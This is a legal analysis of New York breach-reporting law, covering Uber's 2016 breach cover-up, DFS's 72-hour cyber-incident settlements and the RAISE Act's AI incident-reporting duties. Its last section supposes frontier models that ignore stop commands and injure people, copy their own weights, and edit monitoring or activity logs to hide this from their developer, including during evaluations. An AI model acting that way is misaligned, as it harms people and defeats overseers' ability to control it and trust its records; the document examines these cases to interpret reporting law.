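In return, the hackers signed a non-disclosure agreement. They promised not to tell anyone about the weaknesses or their dealings with Uber, and declared that they "did not take or store any data". Clark testified that this line was Sullivan's idea. When Clark pointed out that it was incorrect, Sullivan told him it would stay. The hackers first signed under pseudonyms. Uber later identified them and got them to sign again under their real names.

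Few people at the company knew. "This can't get out," Sullivan told one of his staff. He told the chief executive, Travis Kalanick, that the hackers had signed. He did not tell the general counsel, although he told colleagues that he had. The Massachusetts complaint alleged that Uber's top executives had directed the cover-up, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *AG Healey Leads Multistate Coalition in Reaching $148 Million Settlement With Uber* (2018).

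### How the breach came out

In spring 2017, Uber's board asked a law firm to look into the security team because of an unrelated lawsuit over trade secrets in self-driving cars. The firm came across the breach and the payment, which no regulator had found, and the board then hired forensic investigators.

Dara Khosrowshahi took over as chief executive that autumn. Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said the hackers had downloaded nothing, and he left out how much Uber had paid. When Khosrowshahi learned the truth, he fired Sullivan and made the breach public in late November 2017. Tony West, the new chief legal officer, recalled in *Turning the Page on the 2016 Data Breach* (2018) that he spent his first day at Uber phoning regulators. Khosrowshahi has said Uber should have told them in 2016, according to Insurance Journal's *Uber Settles with States for $148M Over Failure to Disclose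 Data Breach* (2018).

The Attorney General's announcement doesn't give the date in 2017 when the law firm made its discovery. Some of the year's delay may therefore have come from the board's own inquiry, after the company had stopped hiding the breach. No one seems to have taken separate action against the company for that part of the delay.

### Why this was concealment and not only delay

Uber waited a year, which is not especially long compared with the other cases, but it took active steps to stop anyone from finding out. Bombas, which waited longer, told the card companies about its breach, and CoPilot went to the FBI.

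Uber paid the hackers to keep quiet as well as to delete the data, which made the payment a form of concealment. A company could pay only for deletion and still write to its customers the same week. The false statement in the agreement made the concealment worse, because an auditor or new executive who found the document would have read that researchers had found a flaw and taken nothing. Calling the payment a bounty gave it an innocent explanation, though a weak one, since the amount was ten times the usual maximum.

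Section 899-aa has no exception for cases where the thieves promise to delete the data. Uber's best defence is that it tracked the hackers down and got assurances that they had deleted it. If they had, its drivers may have been safer than the victims of many breaches that companies disclosed promptly. But the assurances came from people who had just extorted $100,000, and the drivers had no chance to decide how far to trust them.

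In New York, a company that takes steps to hide a breach now loses the protection of the six-year limit on lawsuits, which was not the case in 2016. A paid agreement to keep quiet is probably as clear an example of such a step as any.

### What the 2018 settlement required

On 26 September 2018 all fifty states and the District of Columbia announced a $148 million settlement with Uber, the largest multistate data breach settlement up to then, according to the New Jersey Attorney General's Office. Each state filed its own judgment based on a shared draft, and the Alaska Superior Court's *Final Judgment and Consent Decree* (2018) still has the placeholder "[STATE]" in one clause. New York's announcement summarises the same duties. The details in the table come from the Superior Court of the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment and Consent Decree* (2018).

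| Subject | What Uber had to do | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Breach notice | Obey the notice law, and have a lawyer decide in each case whether notice is due and record the decision | No end date |
| Reports to the states | List, every quarter, each data incident that any US law required Uber to report to a government body | Two years |
| Outside assessor | Pay an independent expert to assess its security within a year and every two years after that | Ten years after the first assessment |
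| Code-sharing sites | Keep readable login keys to personal data out of code on such sites, unless a security executive has approved the safeguards | Ten years |
| Reports to the board | Report each quarter on data incidents, including any payment above $5,000 to an outsider who reported one | No end date |
| Corporate integrity programme | Run a hotline and yearly training, and have a compliance executive report misconduct to the board or a board committee | No end date |

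The assessor's reports go to the California Attorney General, who can pass copies to the other states on request.

Several of these terms respond to what Uber had done. The rule on code-sharing sites covers the weakness that hackers had used twice. The $5,000 threshold is half the usual maximum bounty, so had these terms been in force, the board should have heard about a $100,000 payment within about three months. Someone could still hide a payment by leaving it out of the report, but then the report to the board would also be false.

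The lawyer's decision is a weaker safeguard than it looks. Sullivan already had a lawyer, Clark, working on the problem, and Clark's objection to the false line changed nothing. The settlement requires the written decision to go to the security executive and to a legal department supervisor ranked associate general counsel or higher. In November 2016 Sullivan was both security chief and deputy general counsel, so he could arguably have been both recipients. The rule would still have forced a named lawyer to state in writing whether the company had to tell its drivers.

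The settlement sets no deadline in days for notice. Uber has to follow each state's law, which in the District of Columbia, as in New York at the time, required notice without unreasonable delay. Uber's response plan must cover any event that it reasonably believes might be a data incident, so the process begins on suspicion. But the lawyer decides only after Uber has determined that an incident took place, and that determination has no time limit.

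If a state thinks Uber has broken the security, reporting or integrity terms, it must normally write to Uber first and allow thirty days for an answer. This doesn't apply to the basic duty to obey the notice law, so the state could go straight to court over another late notice.

### How the states divided the money

The judgment specifies only that the $148 million is "to be distributed as agreed by the Attorneys General". Three of them gave both their share and the number of affected drivers. Connecticut's figures come from WSHU's *Uber Agrees To $148 Million Settlement Over Data Breach* (2018), New Hampshire's from its Department of Justice's *New Hampshire Joins $148 million Settlement with Uber Over Data Breach* (2018), and the District of Columbia's from its Office of the Attorney General.

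| | Share | Affected drivers | Share per driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | $4.5 million | 3,500 | $1,286 |
| New Hampshire | $672,822.71 | 763 | $882 |
| District of Columbia | $2,620,711.81 | More than 7,000 | Less than $375 |
| Whole settlement | $148 million | About 607,000 | $244 |

The states didn't divide the money by number of drivers or by population. Connecticut got more than three times as much per driver as the District, and New Jersey, with more than twice Connecticut's population, received less than Connecticut did, $3.75 million. A minimum share for small states might explain New Hampshire's figure, since Alaska received a similar $584,000, according to the Alaska Department of Law's *Alaska Attorney General announces $148 million settlement with Uber over data breach* (2018). Leading the investigation may also have increased a state's share, since Massachusetts, which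 led it, received $7.1 million.

New York received about $5.1 million. Its announcement doesn't give the number of drivers in the state, and because the other states' shares are so uneven, a per-driver figure would be a poor measure of the penalty for hiding a breach.

Only part of the money went to drivers. Alaska promised $100 to each affected driver, and Connecticut's Attorney General said most of his state's share would go to drivers. Massachusetts put $6.5 million into its general fund.

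### What a repeat offence changed

The 2016 settlement strengthened the Attorney General's case, even though section 899-aa doesn't set a higher penalty for a second violation. A civil penalty requires a knowing or reckless violation, and Uber, unlike Bombas, could hardly claim not to have known about the duty. It had paid to settle a case over late notice of stolen driver's licence numbers only ten months before hackers told it they had stolen more.

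The 2018 settlement also resolved a separate allegation that Uber had violated its 2016 settlement with the state. The announcement doesn't specify which terms Uber violated, but the most likely one is its promise to obey section 899-aa. Uber may also have broken its promise about multi-factor authentication, since the hackers got into the GitHub account with stolen credentials. If the 2016 settlement was an assurance of discontinuance, any violation would also have counted as prima facie proof against Uber in the next case.

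It is much harder to see the effect of the repeat offence in the settlement amounts. New York's share was 255 times the first penalty, but the second breach was also far bigger, and Uber waited longer to disclose it and had covered it up. The other states' shares are a better comparison. New York got less than Massachusetts and only a little more than Connecticut, even though it had an earlier settlement to enforce and a leading role in the investigation. Uber's history may have raised the total for every state, but there is no sign that New York received extra because of it.

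As a deterrent, the first penalty failed. $20,000 was a fifth of what Uber then paid two hackers to keep quiet.

### The case against Joseph Sullivan

Federal prosecutors charged Sullivan in 2020, and in October 2022 a jury convicted him of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, which means knowing about a federal felony and concealing it from the authorities. Neither charge depended on a state notice law.

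The obstruction charge rested on Uber's duty to disclose the breach to the FTC. The agency's written questions required Uber to provide information about any unauthorised access to personal data, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California. Sullivan knew the investigation well because he had testified in it and supervised some of Uber's official statements. After the hack, he approved new statements that Uber's stored data was encrypted, although the hackers had just downloaded unencrypted data.

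On appeal, Sullivan argued that he personally had no duty to disclose to the FTC, and that the judge should have told the jury to consider this. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, did not decide whether he had such a duty. It held that the jury must have found that he wilfully caused Uber to breach a duty that Uber admittedly had, which is enough for a conviction. Sullivan also pointed out that he had told Kalanick, but the court rejected that argument in a footnote.

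In his defence against the misprision charge, Sullivan argued that the non-disclosure agreement had authorised the hackers' access after the fact, leaving no felony to conceal. The court replied that access must be authorised when it happens, because otherwise hackers could steal data and demand retroactive immunity along with a ransom. Sullivan had been a federal prosecutor in a unit that handled hacking, so the jury could infer that he knew the hack was a felony.

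In May 2023 the trial judge sentenced Uber's former security officer to three years' probation, 200 hours of community service and a $50,000 fine. The Ninth Circuit upheld the conviction in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 29 June 2026, so the conviction stands (MLex, *Former Uber security officer denied US high court review of conviction*, 2026).

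The two hackers pleaded guilty in 2019, according to Sidley's *White Collar* (2022). Uber avoided prosecution under a July 2022 agreement in which it admitted that its staff had hidden the breach from the FTC. Prosecutors credited the new management with investigating promptly and disclosing the breach. They also weighed the company's cooperation, its spending on compliance and the $148 million it had already paid the states.

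An executive who hides a breach when no agency is investigating the company would not face the same obstruction charge, because that offence requires a pending proceeding, though misprision does not.

### How far the case works as a precedent

No court ruled that Uber broke section 899-aa. New York's announcement says without qualification that Uber did, but Uber agreed to the shared judgment "without trial or adjudication" and admitted nothing. So a company facing a similar claim can tell a judge that Uber simply chose to pay.

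No one can tell how much of the $148 million was for the late notice, because the settlement resolved claims under the notice and consumer protection laws of fifty-one jurisdictions and covered weak security as well as the cover-up. The whole settlement comes to $244 per affected driver, compared with about $22 per New Yorker for Bombas. The difference could mean that attorneys general charge much more for concealment than for delay, but it could also have a simpler explanation, which is that Uber had more money than Bombas.

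The case is better evidence of what the Attorney General can obtain in a negotiation. New York received $5.1 million, thirty-four times section 899-aa's $150,000 cap on penalties at the time, so the cap did not limit what Uber agreed to pay. Disclosure by new management helped the company avoid prosecution, but Uber still had to make a record payment to the states.

The case offers almost no guidance on how late is too late. A year is an unreasonable delay on any reading, so nobody had to decide where the line was. A fixed deadline wouldn't have made the facts more instructive. The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €600,000 over the same breach under a rule that requires notice within 72 hours, as Hunton (2018) noted, and Uber had missed that deadline by about a year. A company that sends its letters ten days late, without having paid anyone or hidden anything, can't tell from either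 outcome what it would owe.

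## How has New York enforced the 72-hour deadline it already has?

Since 2017, DFS has required the financial firms it regulates to report cyberattacks within 72 hours. In at least four settlements it accused a firm of missing that deadline, and the quickest of the four firms took more than four months to report. The cases matter for AI because DIGIT, the office that will receive AI incident reports from 1 January 2027, is part of DFS.

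### Which incidents firms must report

Section 500.17 of DFS's cybersecurity rule, 23 NYCRR Part 500, requires a firm to report as promptly as possible, and no later than 72 hours after "determining that a cybersecurity incident has occurred". DFS regulates more than 3,000 institutions, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Data Breach Requirements Set Reporting Tone Nationally* (2024).

Most attacks don't need a report. The current text, in the department's *Second Amendment to 23 NYCRR 500* (2023), calls any attempt to get into a system without permission a cybersecurity "event", even if the attempt fails. An event at the firm, an affiliate or an outside contractor becomes a reportable "incident" only if it does at least one of these things:

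- affects the firm and obliges it to notify some other government body or supervisor
- is reasonably likely to do material harm to a material part of the firm's normal operations
- puts ransomware into a material part of the firm's systems

The 72-hour deadline covers incidents that a company must report to another government body. These include most thefts of customer data, because section 899-aa requires companies to report them to the Attorney General. An insurer that loses one customer's Social Security number therefore has up to thirty days to tell the customer but only 72 hours to tell DFS.

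The report can be incomplete, since the firm has to update DFS as it learns more. If a DFS-regulated firm pays an extortionist, as Uber paid its hackers, it must now report the payment to the department within 24 hours. Within 30 days it must also explain in writing why it had to pay and what alternatives it considered.

### When a firm has "determined" that an incident occurred

The rule doesn't define "determining", so a firm could argue that it hasn't determined anything until its forensic investigators finish. When DFS first proposed the rule in 2016, some commenters also wanted a time limit for identifying a breach, according to the department's *Assessment of Public Comments for New Part 500 to 23 NYCRR*, but Section 500.17 has none.

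DFS's published answers to common questions help firms only a little with the deadline. When asked in 2017 when firms must report, DFS repeated that they have 72 hours from a determination, according to the law firm Scarinci Hollenbeck. Under another answer, discussed by Troutman Pepper (2022), a financial firm must itself report a breach at a contractor, even if the contractor has already told DFS on the firm's behalf. Big I New York's *Reporting Cybersecurity Incidents* tells the association's member insurance agents that the deadline could start when their technology staff confirm a hack, or when a contractor tells them about one.

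The best evidence of how DFS interprets the word is its settlement with the dental insurer Delta Dental, announced on 30 April 2026. Delta Dental used MOVEit Transfer, a file-transfer tool. In May 2023, a criminal group began exploiting a flaw in the tool that its maker hadn't known about. Delta Dental notified DFS on 15 December 2023, according to WilmerHale's *Incident Response and Data Retention Protocols at Center of NYDFS Enforcement Action* (2026).

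| Possible start | What Delta Dental knew | Report due | Days late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2023 | Someone had planted a malicious file on its MOVEit server | 4 June | 194 |
| 6 July 2023 | Intruders had taken files | 9 July | 159 |
| 27 November 2023 | The forensic review was complete: about 60,000 files, with Social Security numbers and health records among them | 30 November | 15 |

Neither WilmerHale nor Hunton specifies which date started the 72 hours, but July seems most likely. On 1 June the company had found and removed malicious files but had no evidence that anyone had taken data, so it probably did not yet have to notify another government body. Hunton describes the company as "becoming aware" of the incident in June and "determining" in July that it affected consumer data.

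WilmerHale reads the settlement as a warning that companies should report while the forensic work is still going on. That is probably right, because DFS's case relied on what Delta Dental knew in the summer. But the settlement doesn't quite prove it. Delta Dental was fifteen days late even counting from the end of the forensic review, so DFS could have charged it with late notice under the reading of the rule most favorable to the company. None of the four settlements involves a company that reported within 72 hours of its final forensic report, which would test WilmerHale's reading.

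### The other late reports

DFS's rule applied to Carnival because the cruise company was registered to sell life, health and accident insurance in New York. In May 2019 its security staff noticed that a company email account was sending spam to colleagues. Cybersecurity Dive reported that intruders had got into 124 employee accounts. The accounts held passport and driver's licence numbers. Carnival told DFS in April 2020. JD Supra's *New York DFS Penalizes Carnival Cruises* counts the 72 hours from May 2019, when the company first became aware of the event. That starts the clock at an earlier stage of discovery than a July start would for Delta Dental, since in May Carnival knew about the spam but may not have known what data the intruders had reached. The delay was at least ten months, so DFS did not need to settle the exact start date.

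Carnival paid $5 million in June 2022, partly over three later attacks. DFS also charged it with failing to use multi-factor authentication, training staff poorly, and having weak procedures for detecting unauthorised access. Firms must certify each year that they comply with the rule, and DFS found Carnival's certifications improper in three successive years (Willkie, 2022).

Healthplex, another dental insurer, discovered in November 2021 that an employee had fallen for a phishing email. *You've Got Mail* (Charfoos, Reed and colleagues, 2025) reports that the company told DFS in April 2022. According to National Law Review, DFS alleged that Healthplex waited more than four months after determining that the event was reportable. The employee's mailbox contained twelve years of email, so DFS also faulted the company for having no adequate policy on deleting old data. Healthplex also lacked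 multi-factor authentication and had wrongly certified its compliance. It paid $2 million in August 2025 and agreed to hire an independent auditor.

A mortgage lender called Residential never reported its incident. In 2019 a criminal got into an employee's email four times before the employee told the IT department, and the IT staff investigated no further after finding the unauthorised access. DFS examiners discovered the incident during a routine examination in 2020, according to Hinshaw's *New York DFS Fines Mortgage Lender $1.5M* (2021).

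A firm also can't avoid the deadline by failing to investigate. DFS charged Residential with failing both to investigate thoroughly and to report (Goodwin, 2021).

| Company | Likely start of the deadline | Told DFS | Other violations charged | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residential (2021) | 2019 | Never; examiners found out in 2020 | Poor investigation, no proper risk assessment | $1.5 million |
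| Carnival (2022) | May 2019 | April 2020 | No multi-factor authentication, poor training and detection, improper certifications | $5 million |
| Healthplex (2025) | November 2021 | April 2022 | No multi-factor authentication, no adequate deletion policy, improper certifications | $2 million |
| Delta Dental (2026) | Probably 6 July 2023 | 15 December 2023 | Weak deletion policy, inadequate incident response policy and plan | $2.25 million |

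### Has DFS penalized a report that was only days late?

No known settlement shows DFS penalizing a firm for being late by hours or days. The Bloomberg Law article comes closest to claiming otherwise, and it deserves some weight because Brian Montgomery, a former DFS deputy superintendent, co-wrote it. It describes a $10 million penalty that the federal Securities and Exchange Commission imposed on the owner of the New York Stock Exchange for waiting five days to report a breach, then adds that DFS "has imposed similar fines" without naming one. "Similar" may mean similar in size, or it may refer to fines for lateness in general.

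DFS can penalize even a short delay. Under the rule, a single failure to meet an obligation is a violation, and so is a material failure to comply for any 24-hour period. A report that arrives on the fourth day therefore breaks the rule.

DFS can also deal with a short delay without a public penalty. It examines the firms it licenses, and the rule's list of penalty factors mentions disciplinary letters, letters of instruction and problems that examiners have told a firm to fix. A firm that reports a day late might get only one of those letters. If it reports late again, its failure to respond to the letter counts against it. So the lack of published cases is weak evidence that DFS ignores short delays, though it suggests that a first short delay, with nothing else wrong, is unlikely to lead to a large public settlement.

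### How much of the payment is for lateness?

Each firm paid a single penalty for all its violations, and the rule sets no amount for any of them. In setting a penalty, DFS must weigh fifteen listed factors and anything else that justice requires. Some factors relate directly to a late report, such as how long the violation lasted, whether it was deliberate, and whether consumers got accurate and timely notice. Others, such as the firm's wealth and cooperation, have nothing to do with timing but could change the total substantially.

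Similar cases without a late report would help for comparison. In October 2025 eight car insurers agreed to pay DFS $19 million over online attacks in 2021 (Appel, 2025). The law firm Wiley's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard* uses those penalties to stress the importance of timely reporting, but it doesn't identify any of the eight as having reported late. It describes weak controls that let intruders take driver's licence numbers from online quote tools. On that evidence, the $19 million shouldn't be counted as a penalty for late notice.

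The eight insurers paid an average of about $2.4 million each, slightly more than Delta Dental and Healthplex paid with late notice among the charges. If DFS added a large amount for lateness, Delta Dental and Healthplex should have paid more than the car insurers, unless their other failings were much less serious. The average hides whatever differences there were among the eight, so this is only a rough check. (The money transmitter Order Express paid much less in August 2026, $250,000, also with no late-notice charge, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026). But it was small enough to qualify for an exemption from parts of the rule.)

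The Delta Dental case comes closest to being about lateness alone. The attackers used a previously unknown flaw, and no reported charge concerned the lack of a basic defence such as multi-factor authentication. DFS acknowledged that the company had investigated promptly, according to Willkie's *NYDFS reaches $2.25 million cybersecurity settlement with Delta Dental* (2026). Two of the charges concerned reporting. The company gave notice late, and its incident response plan didn't adequately cover the duty to report to regulators. DFS also charged it with keeping files too long, with no written policy for changing how long it kept them. The company paid $2.25 million, and it can't deduct the penalty from its taxes or claim it from an insurer.

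Apart from Uber's settlement, these sums are much larger than any the Attorney General has obtained over late notice. The next largest was CoPilot's $130,000, and Residential paid DFS more than eleven times that. The DFS cases involved more charges and probably larger companies, and DFS wasn't bound by the $250,000 cap in section 899-aa.

### When two offices act on the same breach

A company that settles with one office can still face penalties from another. Carnival paid DFS $5 million and, in the same week, agreed to pay $1.25 million to a group of state attorneys general. *Expensive week for Carnival Corp* explains that the states' settlement covered only the 2019 breach, while the DFS case covered all four incidents. Healthplex faced a separate state case in 2023, then paid DFS in 2025 over the same breach, and both cases faulted its lack of multi-factor authentication, according to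 *NYDFS secures $2 million cybersecurity settlement with Healthplex, Inc* (2025). DFS must consider other agencies' penalties when it sets its own, but the rule doesn't require it to subtract them.

The state has divided the work differently for AI incidents. DIGIT will receive the reports, and the Attorney General will bring the penalty actions. DFS expects insurers to report early and then send updates. DIGIT's staff may well expect the same, though this is an inference from DFS's record. Such an expectation wouldn't bind the Attorney General, who has to apply the RAISE Act's own trigger.

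### Does a short deadline produce too many reports?

Businesses object that rules like this one make firms report incidents that don't matter. While DFS was revising the rule, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) warned in a letter to the department that many trivial reports would waste companies' time and make the important reports harder to use. It mostly criticized the triggers for reporting, not the 72-hour deadline, but a short deadline makes a loose trigger worse because the firm must decide whether to report before it knows how serious the incident is.

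The Chamber objected mainly to a proposed duty to report whenever an intruder got into a "privileged account", meaning a login with special powers such as creating other accounts. It wanted DFS to limit the duty to intrusions that materially harmed the firm. It also worried about incidents at affiliates and contractors. One company had asked the Chamber how it could report an incident its contractor had never mentioned.

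DFS went further than the Chamber had asked on privileged accounts and dropped that trigger from the final rule. Under the final wording, the 72 hours start when the firm determines that an incident has occurred. This reasonably answers the question about contractors, because a firm can't make that determination about a breach it hasn't heard of. DFS also narrowed the duty to update a report to material changes and information that wasn't available before.

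DFS refused the Chamber's other main request, a "safe harbor" that would protect firms from legal liability if they followed the rule. Some commenters had wanted similar protection for firms that admit noncompliance in their annual filing. DFS replied that such admissions could reveal very serious flaws, and that protection might lead many firms to file them just to avoid enforcement. DFS therefore shared the worry about unnecessary filings, at least for that form, and used it to argue against the protection businesses wanted.

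The settlements offer little support for the idea that firms report too readily. Carnival, Healthplex and Delta Dental all took months to report losing sensitive personal data. But the settlements cover only firms that DFS caught, so they don't show how many others file unnecessary reports. Firms still have the incentive the Chamber described to report incidents they aren't sure count, because a late report can contribute to a penalty in the millions and the rule doesn't penalize an unnecessary one.

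## What must an AI developer report, and when does the clock start?

The RAISE Act requires developers to report four kinds of critical safety incidents, three of which count only once they have caused harm. A developer has 72 hours to report, starting either when it determines that an incident has occurred or when it learns enough to reasonably believe that one has.

The duty applies to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, an AI model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer is large if it and its affiliates together had revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Large frontier developers have further duties, and only they face the Act's penalties for failing to report. The duty applies wherever the developer has its headquarters, as long as the model is developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New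 York. A business that only uses someone else's model has no duty to report. If a hospital's AI agent injures a patient, the reporting duty belongs to the developer of the underlying model.

### The four kinds of incident

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) defines the kinds of critical safety incident. The first kind involves a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who copies them has the model. Accessing, altering or taking the weights without authorisation is a critical safety incident if it results in death or bodily injury. For example, it would be one if thieves copied a model's weights in March, removed its safeguards, and used their copy in June to shut down a hospital's ventilators, killing a patient. If the thieves have the weights but nobody has been harmed, the developer has nothing to report, even if the thieves work for a hostile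 government.

Mass harm is the second kind. The Act's phrase is "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of these things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
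- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

A model that attacks a payments company without human supervision and destroys $1.4 billion of equipment and data has caused a reportable incident. The same attack would not be reportable if it did $600 million of damage and injured nobody, even if the company's shares also lost $5 billion in value, because the Act doesn't count lost equity value as property damage. The definition also excludes lawful federal activity, information that people could already find in similar form outside an AI model, and harm involving a combination of software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

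The third kind is loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury. The injury doesn't have to be serious, so a broken arm would be enough if an agent running a warehouse's robots ignored a stop command and a robot hurt a worker. But a model that copies itself to an outside server and runs there for a week without hurting anyone has not caused an incident of this kind. The Act doesn't define loss of control or specify whether the developer or the user must have lost it. It therefore probably covers the warehouse case, where the user couldn't stop the robots but the developer might have been able to cut off the model remotely.

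The fourth kind of incident is deception of the developer, the only kind that requires no harm. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding model in ordinary use inside the company would very likely qualify if it edited its monitoring program's logs to hide that it had been copying its own weights to an outside machine. A model that lies to a customer to close a sale wouldn't qualify, because the customer isn't the developer. The deception must also occur outside an evaluation designed to elicit it and demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", two conditions that are harder to apply.

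### When does a catastrophic risk materialize?

Suppose a model gives expert help with a nerve agent to a terrorist, who releases it and kills three people. The Attorney General could argue that the developer must report this. The definition requires "harm" but sets no minimum amount, and the legislature had this kind of danger in mind, though on a larger scale.

The developer would answer that the Act defines a catastrophic risk by its size, so a risk of more than fifty casualties has not materialized when three people die. This seems the better reading, because a risk materializes when the feared event happens. Oddly, it means that a single broken arm can be reportable if a warehouse robot causes it, while three deaths from a nerve agent may not be.

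The number also affects timing. If the nerve agent puts twenty people in hospital with serious injuries on Monday and the total passes fifty on Thursday, there is no mass-harm incident until Thursday. By Tuesday the developer may be sure that the total will pass fifty, but the Act's test is whether it reasonably believes an incident has already occurred.

A developer might also argue that nobody could have foreseen what happened. Read literally, the law doesn't cover an unforeseeable risk that materializes. Large frontier developers would find this hard to argue, since they have to publish a frontier AI framework that describes how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and a risk discussed there is difficult to call unforeseeable.

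### Deception during a test

Developers often test whether their own models will misbehave. They might tell a model that they plan to shut it down, leave a monitoring file unprotected, and see whether the model tampers with it. If it does, the test has worked. The exclusion is sensible because reporting each result would overwhelm DIGIT with paperwork and give developers a reason to run fewer tests.

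The exclusion's limits depend on what the evaluation was for. For example, a model in a test of hacking skill might break into a dummy server, as it was supposed to, but also falsify its activity log so that the company's monitors don't notice it attacking a second target. The company designed the evaluation to elicit hacking, not deception of the company, so on the wording the exclusion doesn't apply, even though the deception happened during an evaluation. The company could reply that safety evaluations are meant to find bad behaviour of every sort, but "designed to elicit this behavior" suggests a specific purpose, which a test plan written beforehand could prove. The distinction matters because several of the real incidents of 2026 happened during evaluations.

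A model could also break out of a genuine deception test and keep deceiving its developer in the company's real systems. The later deception would probably fall outside "the context of an evaluation", so the exclusion would cover only what the model did inside the test.

### How much more risk is "materially increased"?

The Act doesn't specify what to compare the increased risk with, or how large the increase must be. A developer might estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe from one of its models at 1 in 100,000, then raise the estimate to 1 in 10,000 after finding the edited logs. The estimated risk is now ten times as high, but it has grown by only 0.009 percentage points. A tenfold rise looks material when the harm is more than fifty casualties or $1 billion, but the developer could argue that an increase of 0.009 percentage points is too small to count.

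Few developers will have numbers like these, so the developer's own framework is a more practical measure. The enacted bill, S. 8828, which the New York State Senate publishes, requires a large frontier developer to describe the thresholds it uses to decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. If the deception shows that a model has crossed one of those thresholds, the developer can hardly call the increase immaterial. Smaller frontier developers don't have to publish a framework, so they lack this measure.

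The deceptive conduct has to *demonstrate* the increased risk. Tampering with logs can do this even if the model was always capable of it, by showing that the model is more dangerous than the developer had estimated. A developer might argue that nothing has increased because the model could always have tampered with the logs, but that argument is weak for this reason.

### Two ways to start the 72 hours

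The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, or within 72 hours of learning "facts sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Under the DFS cybersecurity rule, only a determination starts the clock.

Here is an invented case, in which a hospital uses an agent built on a frontier model to manage patients' medication.

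| Time (March 2027) | What happens | Effect on the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 2 March, 09:00 | The hospital phones the developer's support desk. The agent went on changing doses after staff told it to stop, and a patient is injured. | Perhaps none yet, since the developer has only an unchecked complaint |
| Tuesday 2 March, 16:00 | An engineer pulls the logs. The model received the stop command, ignored it and doubled the dose. | The developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so the 72 hours start |
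| Wednesday 3 March, 11:00 | The engineer tells the safety team. A lawyer suggests calling the event "an anomaly under review". | None |
| Friday 5 March, 16:00 | Nobody has told DIGIT. | The report is due |
| Friday 19 March, 10:00 | The incident committee meets and determines that a critical safety incident occurred. | A deadline based only on the determination would start now |
| Monday 22 March, 10:00 | The developer files its report. | It is nearly seventeen days late, although it filed within 72 hours of its determination |

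If the determination were the only trigger, the developer could postpone its deadline by delaying the committee meeting, for example until June. The reasonable-belief trigger depends on what the developer learned on 2 March, so the date of the meeting does not affect it.

The 72-hour clock should run from the earlier of the Act's two triggers, reasonable belief or determination. A developer could argue that the word "or" lets it choose the later deadline, 72 hours after its determination. But a determination almost always comes after the facts that support it, so on that reading the reasonable-belief trigger would have no effect, and courts are reluctant to read a clause in a way that makes it useless. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* likewise advises companies to assess the reasonable-belief trigger while they are still investigating, and not to assume that they can wait for final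 confirmation.

When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill in December 2025, her announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, described the duty as reporting within 72 hours of determining that an incident occurred. It left out the reasonable-belief trigger, so a developer that relied on it would start the clock at the wrong point.

It is not entirely clear whose knowledge counts. In the example, the engineer knew on Tuesday afternoon and the safety team on Wednesday morning. If the company "learns" something only when the safety team does, the report is due at 11:00 on Saturday instead. The law usually treats what employees learn in the course of their jobs as known to the company, so Tuesday is the safer date to count from. It is harder to say whether the morning phone call started the clock. A detailed account from the hospital's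 chief physician might support a reasonable belief without any logs, and the report would then be due at 09:00 on Friday.

The reasonable-belief trigger has the same weakness as a deadline that starts at discovery, because a developer that never looks at its logs may never learn the facts that would start the clock. Large frontier developers are less free to ignore their logs, because their frameworks must describe how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, and failing to follow the framework is itself a violation.

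### Imminent danger and the 24-hour duty

When a developer finds that a critical safety incident has put people in immediate danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency. If the developer in the hospital example also found from the logs that the same fault affects agents in forty other hospitals, it would have to alert an appropriate authority by 16:00 on Wednesday 3 March.

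The developer would still have to report to DIGIT by Friday. The 24-hour notice doesn't replace the 72-hour report, according to DIGIT's official page, as cited in Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

This duty has a gap. It applies only to a critical safety incident and, except in cases of deception, an event does not qualify until it has killed or injured someone or caused a billion dollars of damage. Suppose thieves steal a model's weights and announce that they will use them to attack a hospital tomorrow. Any sensible company would call the police, but on the Act's wording the 24-hour duty would not apply, because nobody has been hurt yet.

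### What goes in the report

The Act asks for four things:

- the date of the incident
- the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident
- a short and plain statement describing it
- whether it was associated with the developer's internal use of a frontier model

An engineer and a lawyer could write the report in an afternoon. It doesn't have to identify the cause or describe a remedy, so a developer can't reasonably say that it needed three weeks. The hardest part is explaining why the incident qualifies, because a developer that reports on a reasonable belief has to make a legal case against itself before it is certain. The Act has no provision stating that a report is not an admission.

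The developer must report the date of the incident but not the date it learned of the incident, even though the deadline depends on the date it learned. A report filed on 22 March about an injury on 1 March could be eighteen days late or on time, depending on when the developer learned of the injury. DIGIT could ask for that date on its form or require it by regulation, since the Act lets it add reporting requirements, including for information after an incident.

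Under the Act, a developer that learns more after its first report "may" file an amended one, whereas the DFS cybersecurity rule requires firms to update their reports. A developer could report an injury on Friday, discover on Monday that there were thirty more, and apparently have no duty to amend. Relying on that would be unwise, because the Act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Repeating the old report's figures would count as a new statement, even if leaving the report uncorrected might not.

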